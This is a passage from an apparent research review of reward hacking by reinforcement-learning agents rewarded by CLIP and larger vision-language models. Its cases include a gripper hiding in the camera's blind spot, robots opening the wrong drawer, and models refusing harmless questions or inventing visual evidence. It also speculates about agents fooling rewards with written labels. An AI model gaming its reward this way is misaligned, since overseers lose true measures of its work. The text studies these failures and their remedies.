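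They tested their explanation by training the same architecture on 640,000 better-matched clips. They also built a modified model, CLIP4MC, whose training sometimes treats a matching clip as a mismatch if the target looks small. This teaches the model to give higher scores when the target is close. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over four runs.

| Task | Original MineCLIP | Retrained on cleaner clips | CLIP4MC |
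|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Fight a spider | 82.7 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4 | 63.6 | 70.4 |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |

The original reward worked well when the agent only had to reach a cow or a sheep and use a tool, or when the monster came to the agent. It did poorly on hunts, where the animal runs away after the first blow. This fits the Go experiments, where the agent learned an exploit in a game it had little chance of winning by ordinary play.

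*Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) describes a similar problem, in which agents trained to hunt with a MineCLIP reward tended to "stare at" the animal from a distance. In an example episode, the reward did not rise consistently as the agent approached a cow. Success on the four hunting tasks ranged from 0% to 5.3%. Agents rewarded only for a kill did no better, at 0% to 2.5%, so the MineCLIP reward did not make agents fail at hunts they would otherwise have learned. Agents could earn the MineCLIP reward by keeping the animal in view, but it gave them little guidance on how to finish the hunt.

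Jiang and Lu replaced this reward with one based on the target's size and position in the image, and success rose to between 29.5% and 71.3%. In a test with two target animals in the scene, removing the extra weight on the centre of the view cut success at hunting a cow from 67.0% to 14.5%. Jiang and Lu suggest that the agent tried to keep both animals in view and so approached neither. If so, the agent was again exploiting the reward through where it pointed the camera.

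### The right place without the right result

Robot arms have ended up near the goal without completing the task. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used Meta-world, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and LIV, a relative of CLIP designed for robots. In the door-opening task, the gripper moved to where it should be after opening the door, but never touched the handle. In the window-closing task, it stopped near the window.

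When the arm was rewarded only for real success, it opened the door 50% of the time. Adding the LIV reward at a weight of 0.05 reduced this to 0% and lowered average success over ten tasks from 37% to 28%. The LIV reward therefore seems to have kept the arm from learning a solution it could otherwise have found. With CLIP in place of LIV, the arm opened the door 60% of the time and averaged 38% over the ten tasks, so CLIP neither helped nor hurt much. These averages come from five runs, and results for individual tasks vary a lot.

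Fu and colleagues also tested Rocamonde and colleagues' cosine reward without adding a reward for real success. Agents trained on it succeeded 0% of the time on all ten tasks, with or without goal-baseline regularization. The result may differ from the humanoid's because a single frame shows a kneel more clearly than it shows contact with a handle. The 0% could come from near misses or an uninformative reward.

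Their fix trains two small networks on top of the frozen encoders to rank frames from successful episodes above frames from failures. A second agent, trained only on real success, takes turns controlling the arm to help it escape from false solutions. Average success rose to 76% with LIV and 70% with CLIP. The method requires a reliable signal of real success, which a designer who turns to CLIP may not have.

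Sontakke and colleagues saw similar near misses with RoboCLIP, whose reward comes from the video model S3D, not CLIP. An arm trained using text descriptions alone learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button. On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a faucet, it sometimes approached the object but failed to finish. When they replaced S3D with a CLIP score for the episode's last frame, the agent learned almost nothing useful. They attribute this to the lack of information about motion, which would mean the reward was uninformative.

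They also chose the best policy by its true reward, the opposite of how Rocamonde and colleagues chose theirs. This makes exploits less likely to appear in the results, because a policy with a high RoboCLIP score and no real success would not be selected.

### Rewards for falling off a cliff

Huang and colleagues directly examined where agents received undeserved rewards. They fine-tuned CLIP and a video version, X-CLIP, on expert play in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to take a key and leave the room, but it earned rewards across large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs. The agents tended to repeat the easiest actions that earned rewards, such as moving in one direction. Huang and colleagues call this reward hacking.

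The undeserved rewards can interfere with an agent that explores well by itself. In Minigrid, a game of navigating rooms and handling objects, an agent with a bonus for seeing new things scored 55.5. Adding one similarity reward lowered the score to 17.3, and adding a different one instead lowered it to 30.9. In Montezuma's Revenge, the same additions barely changed the score.

Missing rewards also did some of the damage in Minigrid. Agents often reached a goal without receiving the reward, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the game's abstract graphics. To compare the two kinds of error, they built artificial rewards from the game's true subgoals. One version left out some deserved rewards, and the other added small undeserved ones at certain locations. The undeserved rewards did more harm. Their thresholded, one-time reward greatly reduced what agents received for falling. Combined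 with the bonus for new observations, it raised the Minigrid score to about 57.

### Cars that barely move

Tests in the driving simulator CARLA produced another ambiguous failure. *VLM-RL* compares its own reward with versions of three earlier ones, training agents on each for a million steps. The cars averaged 0.31 km/h with Baumli and colleagues' reward, 0.15 km/h with Rocamonde and colleagues' reward, and 0.47 km/h with an adaptation of RoboCLIP that scores single frames. They averaged 17.4 km/h with the VLM-RL reward, which also uses information about the car's state. The encoder was ViT-bigG-14, which was also used to train the humanoid to kneel.

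A nearly stationary car could be exploiting the reward, or it may have learned nothing useful. A single frame doesn't show speed, so a parked car may match "a car is driving safely" as well as a moving one does. Parking also avoids collisions, which end the episode, whereas staying below 1 km/h ends it only after 90 seconds. But a reward that only penalized collisions also led to an average speed of 0.01 km/h, which the VLM-RL paper attributes to the lack of a useful learning signal.

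The speeds alone don't show which explanation is right. Comparing the CLIP reward of a parked car with that of a car driving well would help. *DriveVLM-RL*, a later paper from the same group, somewhat supports the view that the reward is uninformative. It argues that fixed prompts miss how a traffic scene develops, including where a pedestrian is heading.

### Why has no agent used a written word?

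The exploits above involve misleading viewpoints, near misses and easy actions. A brief literature search found no run in which an agent learned to write or display text to raise its CLIP reward, though one may exist. Even if none does, agents might still be able to learn this.

The simplest explanation is that most agents had no useful text within reach. The humanoid had nothing to write with, and the Meta-world arm had only the objects in its task. Only the phone agent clearly had a way to write. Adversarial patches are even rarer than useful text, and a robot can't control pixel noise.

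Training may also have been too short for exploits to appear. The Minecraft, Meta-world and driving agents trained for about a million steps, a tenth as long as the humanoid. An agent that happens to complete the task early also has less incentive to explore other behavior. In the phone tasks, the episode ends at the first reward, so the agent cannot collect more.

Finally, researchers may not have looked for exploitation. A success rate doesn't distinguish a policy that exploits the reward from one that learned nothing, since both fail the task. We know about the sky-gazing agent because someone noticed what it was doing. Even a video may not show why the reward is high. For example, when an agent approaches a labelled object, the label may raise the score more than the object does.

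The sticker scenes that Iranmanesh and Liu built for a household robot would allow a direct test of whether an agent learns to exploit a CLIP reward. Researchers could use the CLIP score as a training reward, leave labels and real objects within reach, and continue training after the robot had learned the task. They would need to record the CLIP reward and true success in every episode, then repeat the run with the words on the labels blanked out.

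## Do the larger models that replaced CLIP rewards share the weakness?

Larger vision-language models have taken over much of CLIP's role in robot learning, and policies have exploited them too. Simulated robots have received high reward for stopping in front of a target without reaching it, picking up a nut without placing it, and opening the wrong drawer. Several of these cases are better documented than the CLIP cases because the researchers recorded true success alongside the reward.

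### From a similarity score to an answer in words

A CLIP reward compares two embeddings. A newer reward shows a model one or more camera frames together with the instruction and asks a question, such as whether the robot has finished the task. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, call this explicit prompting and write it as

$$\hat r_t=m(o_{1:t},\,\ell)$$

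where $o_{1:t}$ are the frames so far, $\ell$ is the instruction and $m$ is the model. The answer can be a yes or no, a grade or a percentage. Some teams also fine-tune the model on robot videos. *RoboReward* (2026) introduced models that grade an attempt from 1 to 5, and *Robometer* (2026) introduced one that estimates progress and the probability of success.

These models still depend on what the camera shows, as CLIP rewards do. Many also rely on an image encoder that, like CLIP, was trained contrastively on images and captions, and pass its output to a language model. Google's Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder, and the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL started from SigLIP 2. If the encoder loses a detail, the language model can't recover it. However, the language model usually receives a token for each patch of the image instead of one embedding for the whole, so it gets more detail, including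 any writing in the picture. Dyslexify keeps written words out of CLIP's summary token, so it would offer little protection to a model that reads the patch tokens directly.

Replacing CLIP with a larger model does make the reward more informative. A 2025 student course project tried both kinds of reward on the same small games. In one, the agent had to reach a green square in a grid. CLIP ViT-H-14 scored the goal highest but gave nearly all the other positions scores between 0.53 and 0.58, and the agent never learned the task. When Gemma 3 provided the rewards, with a few scored example pictures in its prompt, the trained agent succeeded every time. In a taxi game, the success rates were 0% with CLIP and 93% with Gemma 3.

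An agent that can learn from a reward can also learn to exploit it, and the same project found a clear case.

### A gripper on the camera's line of sight

In FetchReach, a simulated robot arm must move its gripper to a red target in the air. The students used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the reward and first tested it without training a policy. When the gripper and target lay in a plane parallel to the picture, the reward correlated at 0.6 with how close they were. The correlation fell to 0.1 for random positions and to −0.2 when the two lined up along the camera's line of sight.

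Simple geometry explains why depth is hard to judge. In an idealized camera with focal length $f$, a point at distance $Z$ and sideways position $X$ appears in the picture at

$$u=\frac{fX}{Z}$$

Moving the gripper sideways changes $u$. If the gripper is on the line from the camera to the target, where $X=0$, moving it toward the camera leaves $u$ at zero and changes only its apparent size. If the target is 1.5 metres from the camera and the gripper stops 10 centimetres short, the gripper looks only about 7% larger than it would at the target ($1.5/1.4\approx1.07$) and covers the target just as it would there.

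The trained policy ended up in this blind spot. Across 100 random targets, more than 80% of the gripper's final positions fell in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight. The gripper came within the required 0.05 units of the target in only 7% of attempts. The 2017 robot hand had fooled human judges through the same ambiguity.

The remedy was to add a second viewpoint, with half of the parallel simulations showing the reward model a front view and the other half a side view. A gap in depth in the front view appears as a sideways gap in the side view, so a policy that can't tell which camera is in use does best by actually approaching the target. Success rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units. Most attempts still ended outside the required distance, but they no longer clustered along one line.

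The evidence is limited because it comes from a course project with one robot environment and few training runs, since each took more than 30 hours. The students expected CLIP to have the same blind spot but did not test this. CLIP's score might have been too flat for the policy to learn even the exploit. A second camera also helps only with errors that depend on the viewpoint, so it would not help when the robot chooses the wrong drawer.

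### Perceived and true success

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared different models as the only source of reward for training robots, a comparison missing from most of the CLIP studies. They used 40 tasks in four groups of simulated environments and on a real tabletop arm. Every policy began with random actions and had no demonstrations or success labels.

For each task they plotted perceived success against true success. Perceived success is the highest progress the reward model predicted during an episode, averaged over episodes. True success is the same average for the true reward. A policy with high perceived and low true success has hacked the reward. If both are low, they call the failure "signal-limited", which corresponds to an uninformative reward.

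Because the plot uses the highest value in each episode, a single misjudged frame can make perceived success look high even if the model scored the rest of the episode correctly. The plot can therefore overstate how much reward a policy gained from the model's errors.

Robots reached at least 50% success on 7 of the 40 tasks with GPT-5 as the reward and on 5 with Gemini. Most of the failures were reward hacking. The models misclassified a gripper near an object as a grasp, or a gripper hiding an object as a lift, and the policies learned to produce those views. Gemini's prompt included an instruction to give a conservative estimate when unsure. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

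Schroeder and colleagues built the reward model SOLE-R1 by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. At each step, it receives the first frame, recent frames and its previous progress estimate. It writes a short description of what has changed, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100, which is scaled and clipped to produce the reward. Robots trained with these rewards reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, and when they failed, perceived success was usually low too.

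To find out what went wrong, Schroeder and colleagues watched 100 attempts and gave each failure one main cause.

| Main error of the reward model | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
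| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

There were too few attempts for the small differences to mean much, but the gap in invented successes is large. SOLE-R1 typically failed by missing real progress, such as a latch releasing between two frames. Robots then hovered near an object or kept tapping a handle while the predicted progress stayed low. When SOLE-R1 did reward misleading appearances, it usually predicted moderate progress instead of full completion.

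SOLE-R1 received images from an outside camera and a wrist camera, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini received only the outside view because adding the wrist view had made their rewards worse in a test on ten simple tasks. Some of SOLE-R1's advantage may therefore come from being able to use a second viewpoint.

Tests that removed one part of SOLE-R1's training at a time help show where its resistance comes from. Its training videos included failed attempts, which Schroeder and colleagues made by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations. Without those videos, reward hacking increased substantially, even though the training still included demonstrations played partly backwards. Removing general training on space and time also increased hacking, while removing the written reasoning mostly made the reward flatter and noisier. A reward model apparently has to be trained on near misses labelled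 as failures before it reliably scores them low, and CLIP's captioned web pictures contain few such examples.

### The nut that never reached the peg

Gumbsch and colleagues found that a near miss can earn more reward than success. In their task, a simulated arm in Meta-world had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. After every step, Qwen3-VL-8B received the frames and output 1 for a completed task or 0 otherwise. The collected reward rose over five training runs, but the robot never completed the task.

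The reward model's outputs on demonstrations suggest why. Gumbsch and colleagues cut three successful demonstrations into clips that began at the start and ended at different points. The model marked 5.3% of the clips that ended before the task was complete as successes, but only 0.6% of those that ended after. It often reported success while the robot was still picking up the nut.

A policy can exploit even a 5.3% false positive rate, because that rate is an average over the whole movement. The policy can find the moments that the model misjudges and stay in them, collecting the reward at every step.

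Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the reward model unchanged and rewrites its instruction. A second model proposes a new wording, the reward model tries it on the demonstration clips, and the program keeps the wording if it improves

$$\text{TNR}+0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly scores 0, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly scores 1. With these weights, avoiding false positives counts a hundred times as much as recognizing real successes. For the nut task, the best wording eliminated false positives on the clips and raised correct positives to 14.9%.

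In the main experiments, the model gave a reward only once, at the end of each episode. The new instructions improved success on several simulated tasks and on a real-robot task, putting a lid on a pot. Some of the wordings are odd. Under one instruction for closing a box, the model judges whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and a green dot is visible on top. Those cues may separate the demonstration clips well, but a policy could satisfy them without closing the box. In the reported runs, policies trained with this instruction still closed the box about as often as those trained with the other wordings.

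### Success and wrong drawers rise together

Checking the true success rate would have revealed the problem in the nut task, but Luo and colleagues found a failure that a success rate can hide. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open, and an attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulled that drawer out more than 20 millimetres further without completing the task.

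The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and made the wrong-drawer error in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 252 million parameters of its action-generating network. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt with the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimated probability of success at the last frame was the reward. For comparison, they repeated the training with a reward based on how far the drawer actually opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points over 512 test episodes, averaged over three to five training runs.

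| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True drawer opening | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-drawer failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. The comparison runs used the same task, starting policy and training method, so the learned reward must have caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. With a second starting policy, the increases were smaller, at 8.4 points for success and 3.8 for wrong-drawer failures.

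Few of the new failures replaced successes. Luo and colleagues compared each test episode before and after training, across five runs from the second starting policy. Of the attempts that had achieved little, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. The growth rule explained earlier predicts this pattern, because opening either drawer scored far above the average attempt.

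A standard accuracy test would not have given a warning either, as in the earlier example with labelled fakes. On the first starting policy's attempts, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. Against failures in which hardly anything happened the figure was 91.4%, but against wrong-drawer failures it was 53.9%, barely better than chance. Weighting the two figures by the 352 ordinary and 72 wrong-drawer failures reproduces the total:

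$$\tfrac{352}{424}\times0.914+\tfrac{72}{424}\times0.539\approx0.85$$

*RoboReward* argues that progress on its benchmark is a meaningful indicator of how useful a model will be in training, since more accurate models led to better policies. The drawer results show that good overall accuracy is not always enough. In a test *Robometer* reports, its model correctly detected 18 successes during training and made no false detections. But on drawer attempts that Luo and colleagues recorded in a related experiment, the same model's success test accepted 73% of the real successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures.

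### Which drawer did the instruction name?

Luo and colleagues also rescored the same recordings with different instructions. The table gives Robometer's average score.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer clearly distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But asking for the top drawer raised its score for robots that had opened the middle one, so the word "top" did not direct the model to the right drawer. RoboReward-8B made the same error. When the instruction asked for the top drawer, it gave an average grade of 4.91 for opening the middle drawer and 4.83 for opening the top one.

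This resembles the complaint that cosine rewards score "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" almost alike. A model that answers in words or predicts success from video can still match the general action but miss which object the instruction is about. Subtracting the wrong instruction's score from the right one's, similar to using a baseline prompt with CLIP, made the ranking worse here: a success then outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 19% of the time.

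### On a physical robot

The behaviour carried over to a real Franka arm. Luo and colleagues built a cabinet to match the simulation and tested the simulation-trained policies without further training, running 120 trials for each condition. The starting policy made wrong-drawer errors in 8.3% of trials. The rate was 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true drawer opening as the reward. Success was 10.8% at the start, 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true reward.

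The difference of 14.2 points between the two rewards has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain. The trials show that a habit learned from a faulty reward in simulation can persist on a real robot. The robot did not learn the exploit from real camera images, although Robometer made the same misjudgment on them. On videos of the starting policy's trials, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59 and successes 0.34.

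### Predicting the wrong cube

In a second task, Luo and colleagues predicted the exploit before training. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by position, so swapping the two cubes usually changed which one it stacked. Robometer also gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of the two positions. When the decoy was nearly red, this effect of position outweighed the difference between the cubes.

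They therefore predicted that training would increase wrong stacks if the nearly red decoy was in the favoured position and remove them if the cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase if training mixed nearly red and blue decoys and the target stayed in its original place, because Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the target more easily.

All three predictions held. With the decoy in the favoured position, Robometer training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, Robometer training cut wrong stacks from 18% to zero and raised success to 88% and 84%.

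A test with only one arrangement of the cubes could therefore have made the reward look either excellent or badly exploited. The result is also a reason for caution about the perfect scores in some of the CLIP experiments, since each may depend on how the scene was arranged.

### Scoring a scene that never happened

Luo and colleagues propose using the simulator to remove the undeserved credit. After each attempt, the program restores the stored state for every frame the reward model will receive. It moves the objects that the instruction doesn't name back to their starting positions, leaves the robot and the named object as they were, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames.

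If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer closed again, in its starting position, so the attempt looks like one that achieved little. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-drawer failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, close to the result with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

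Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help, which rules out the rendering itself as the cause. A simpler rule cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so the rule cancelled the reward for nearly all of them. Training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts.

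The repair needs a simulator that stores the position of every object, and it removes only one kind of error. It would not have helped in FetchReach, where the robot's own position was misleading. If a robot brought the camera a card with the goal written on it, re-rendering would put the card back and remove its effect, as long as the program treated the card as a separate object. A robot that moved its camera toward a label on the wall would keep the reward, because the label never moved.

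### A similarity reward on the same tasks

Luo and colleagues also tested LIV, the relative of CLIP that misled a robot arm in the door-opening task. Its reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the last frame and the instruction, so these runs are the closest to a test of a CLIP reward. The runs used more restricted training, in which the policy network stayed fixed and the robot learned only which of 24 fixed patterns of random noise to start from.

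With a blue decoy, LIV failed in all four stacking runs. Before training, the robot stacked the correct cube in 81 of 256 test episodes and the blue one in 72. After training on LIV, it stacked the correct cube in 16 and the blue one in 177, while the LIV cosine rose by less than 0.01 on average. When Luo and colleagues trained on true success instead, the robot stacked the correct cube in 226 episodes and the LIV score fell below its starting value. The reward therefore favoured the wrong result, and a tiny difference in cosine was enough to train the robot towards it.

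The same four LIV policies showed no clear increase in wrong stacks when tested with a nearly red decoy. None of six drawer runs showed a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. In four of those runs, the LIV score rose by about 0.022, roughly three times the gain in the stacking runs, without a clear increase in success. Something other than either drawer must have raised the score, and Luo and colleagues don't identify it. A reward that rises without better performance is a possible sign of reward hacking.

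The same restricted training did more damage with Robometer. In two drawer runs with one of the two training algorithms, wrong-drawer failures rose from 22 to 107 of 128 test episodes, while successes fell from 22 to 8. The selector had learned to choose the highest-scoring noise patterns, which mostly opened the wrong drawer. In this case, tracking the success rate would have revealed the damage.

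### What kind of image did the policies find?

The exploits were ordinary scenes that the reward model misjudged. The robots reached them by moving their arms and nearby objects. None of the reported cases involved written words, adversarial patches or finely tuned pixel noise.

The earlier results with LLaVA suggest that larger models may still be open to those attacks. In those cases, though, the attacker could change the image directly. A robot arm can't do that, but it can easily stop short of a target or pull the wrong handle.

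*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can exploit a reward about images without changing any image. The models in the study answered questions about fixed images, and they exploited the reward through their answers, for example by refusing harmless questions or describing visual evidence that wasn't there. When the reward mainly checked the form of the answer, a larger model judged 42.6% of a 2-billion-parameter model's outputs to be reward hacking, compared with 18.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. These figures compare sizes of the model being trained, not of the reward model.

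The robot experiments provide little evidence about text because text had no useful role in most of them. The two drawers in Luo and colleagues' task differed in position and the cubes differed in colour, so there was no label to confuse with the goal. Some of Schroeder and colleagues' tasks involved objects such as cans, which may carry print, but their review of failures had no separate category for text. They would probably have counted a high score that a label contributed to as an invented success or as credit for looking close to the goal.
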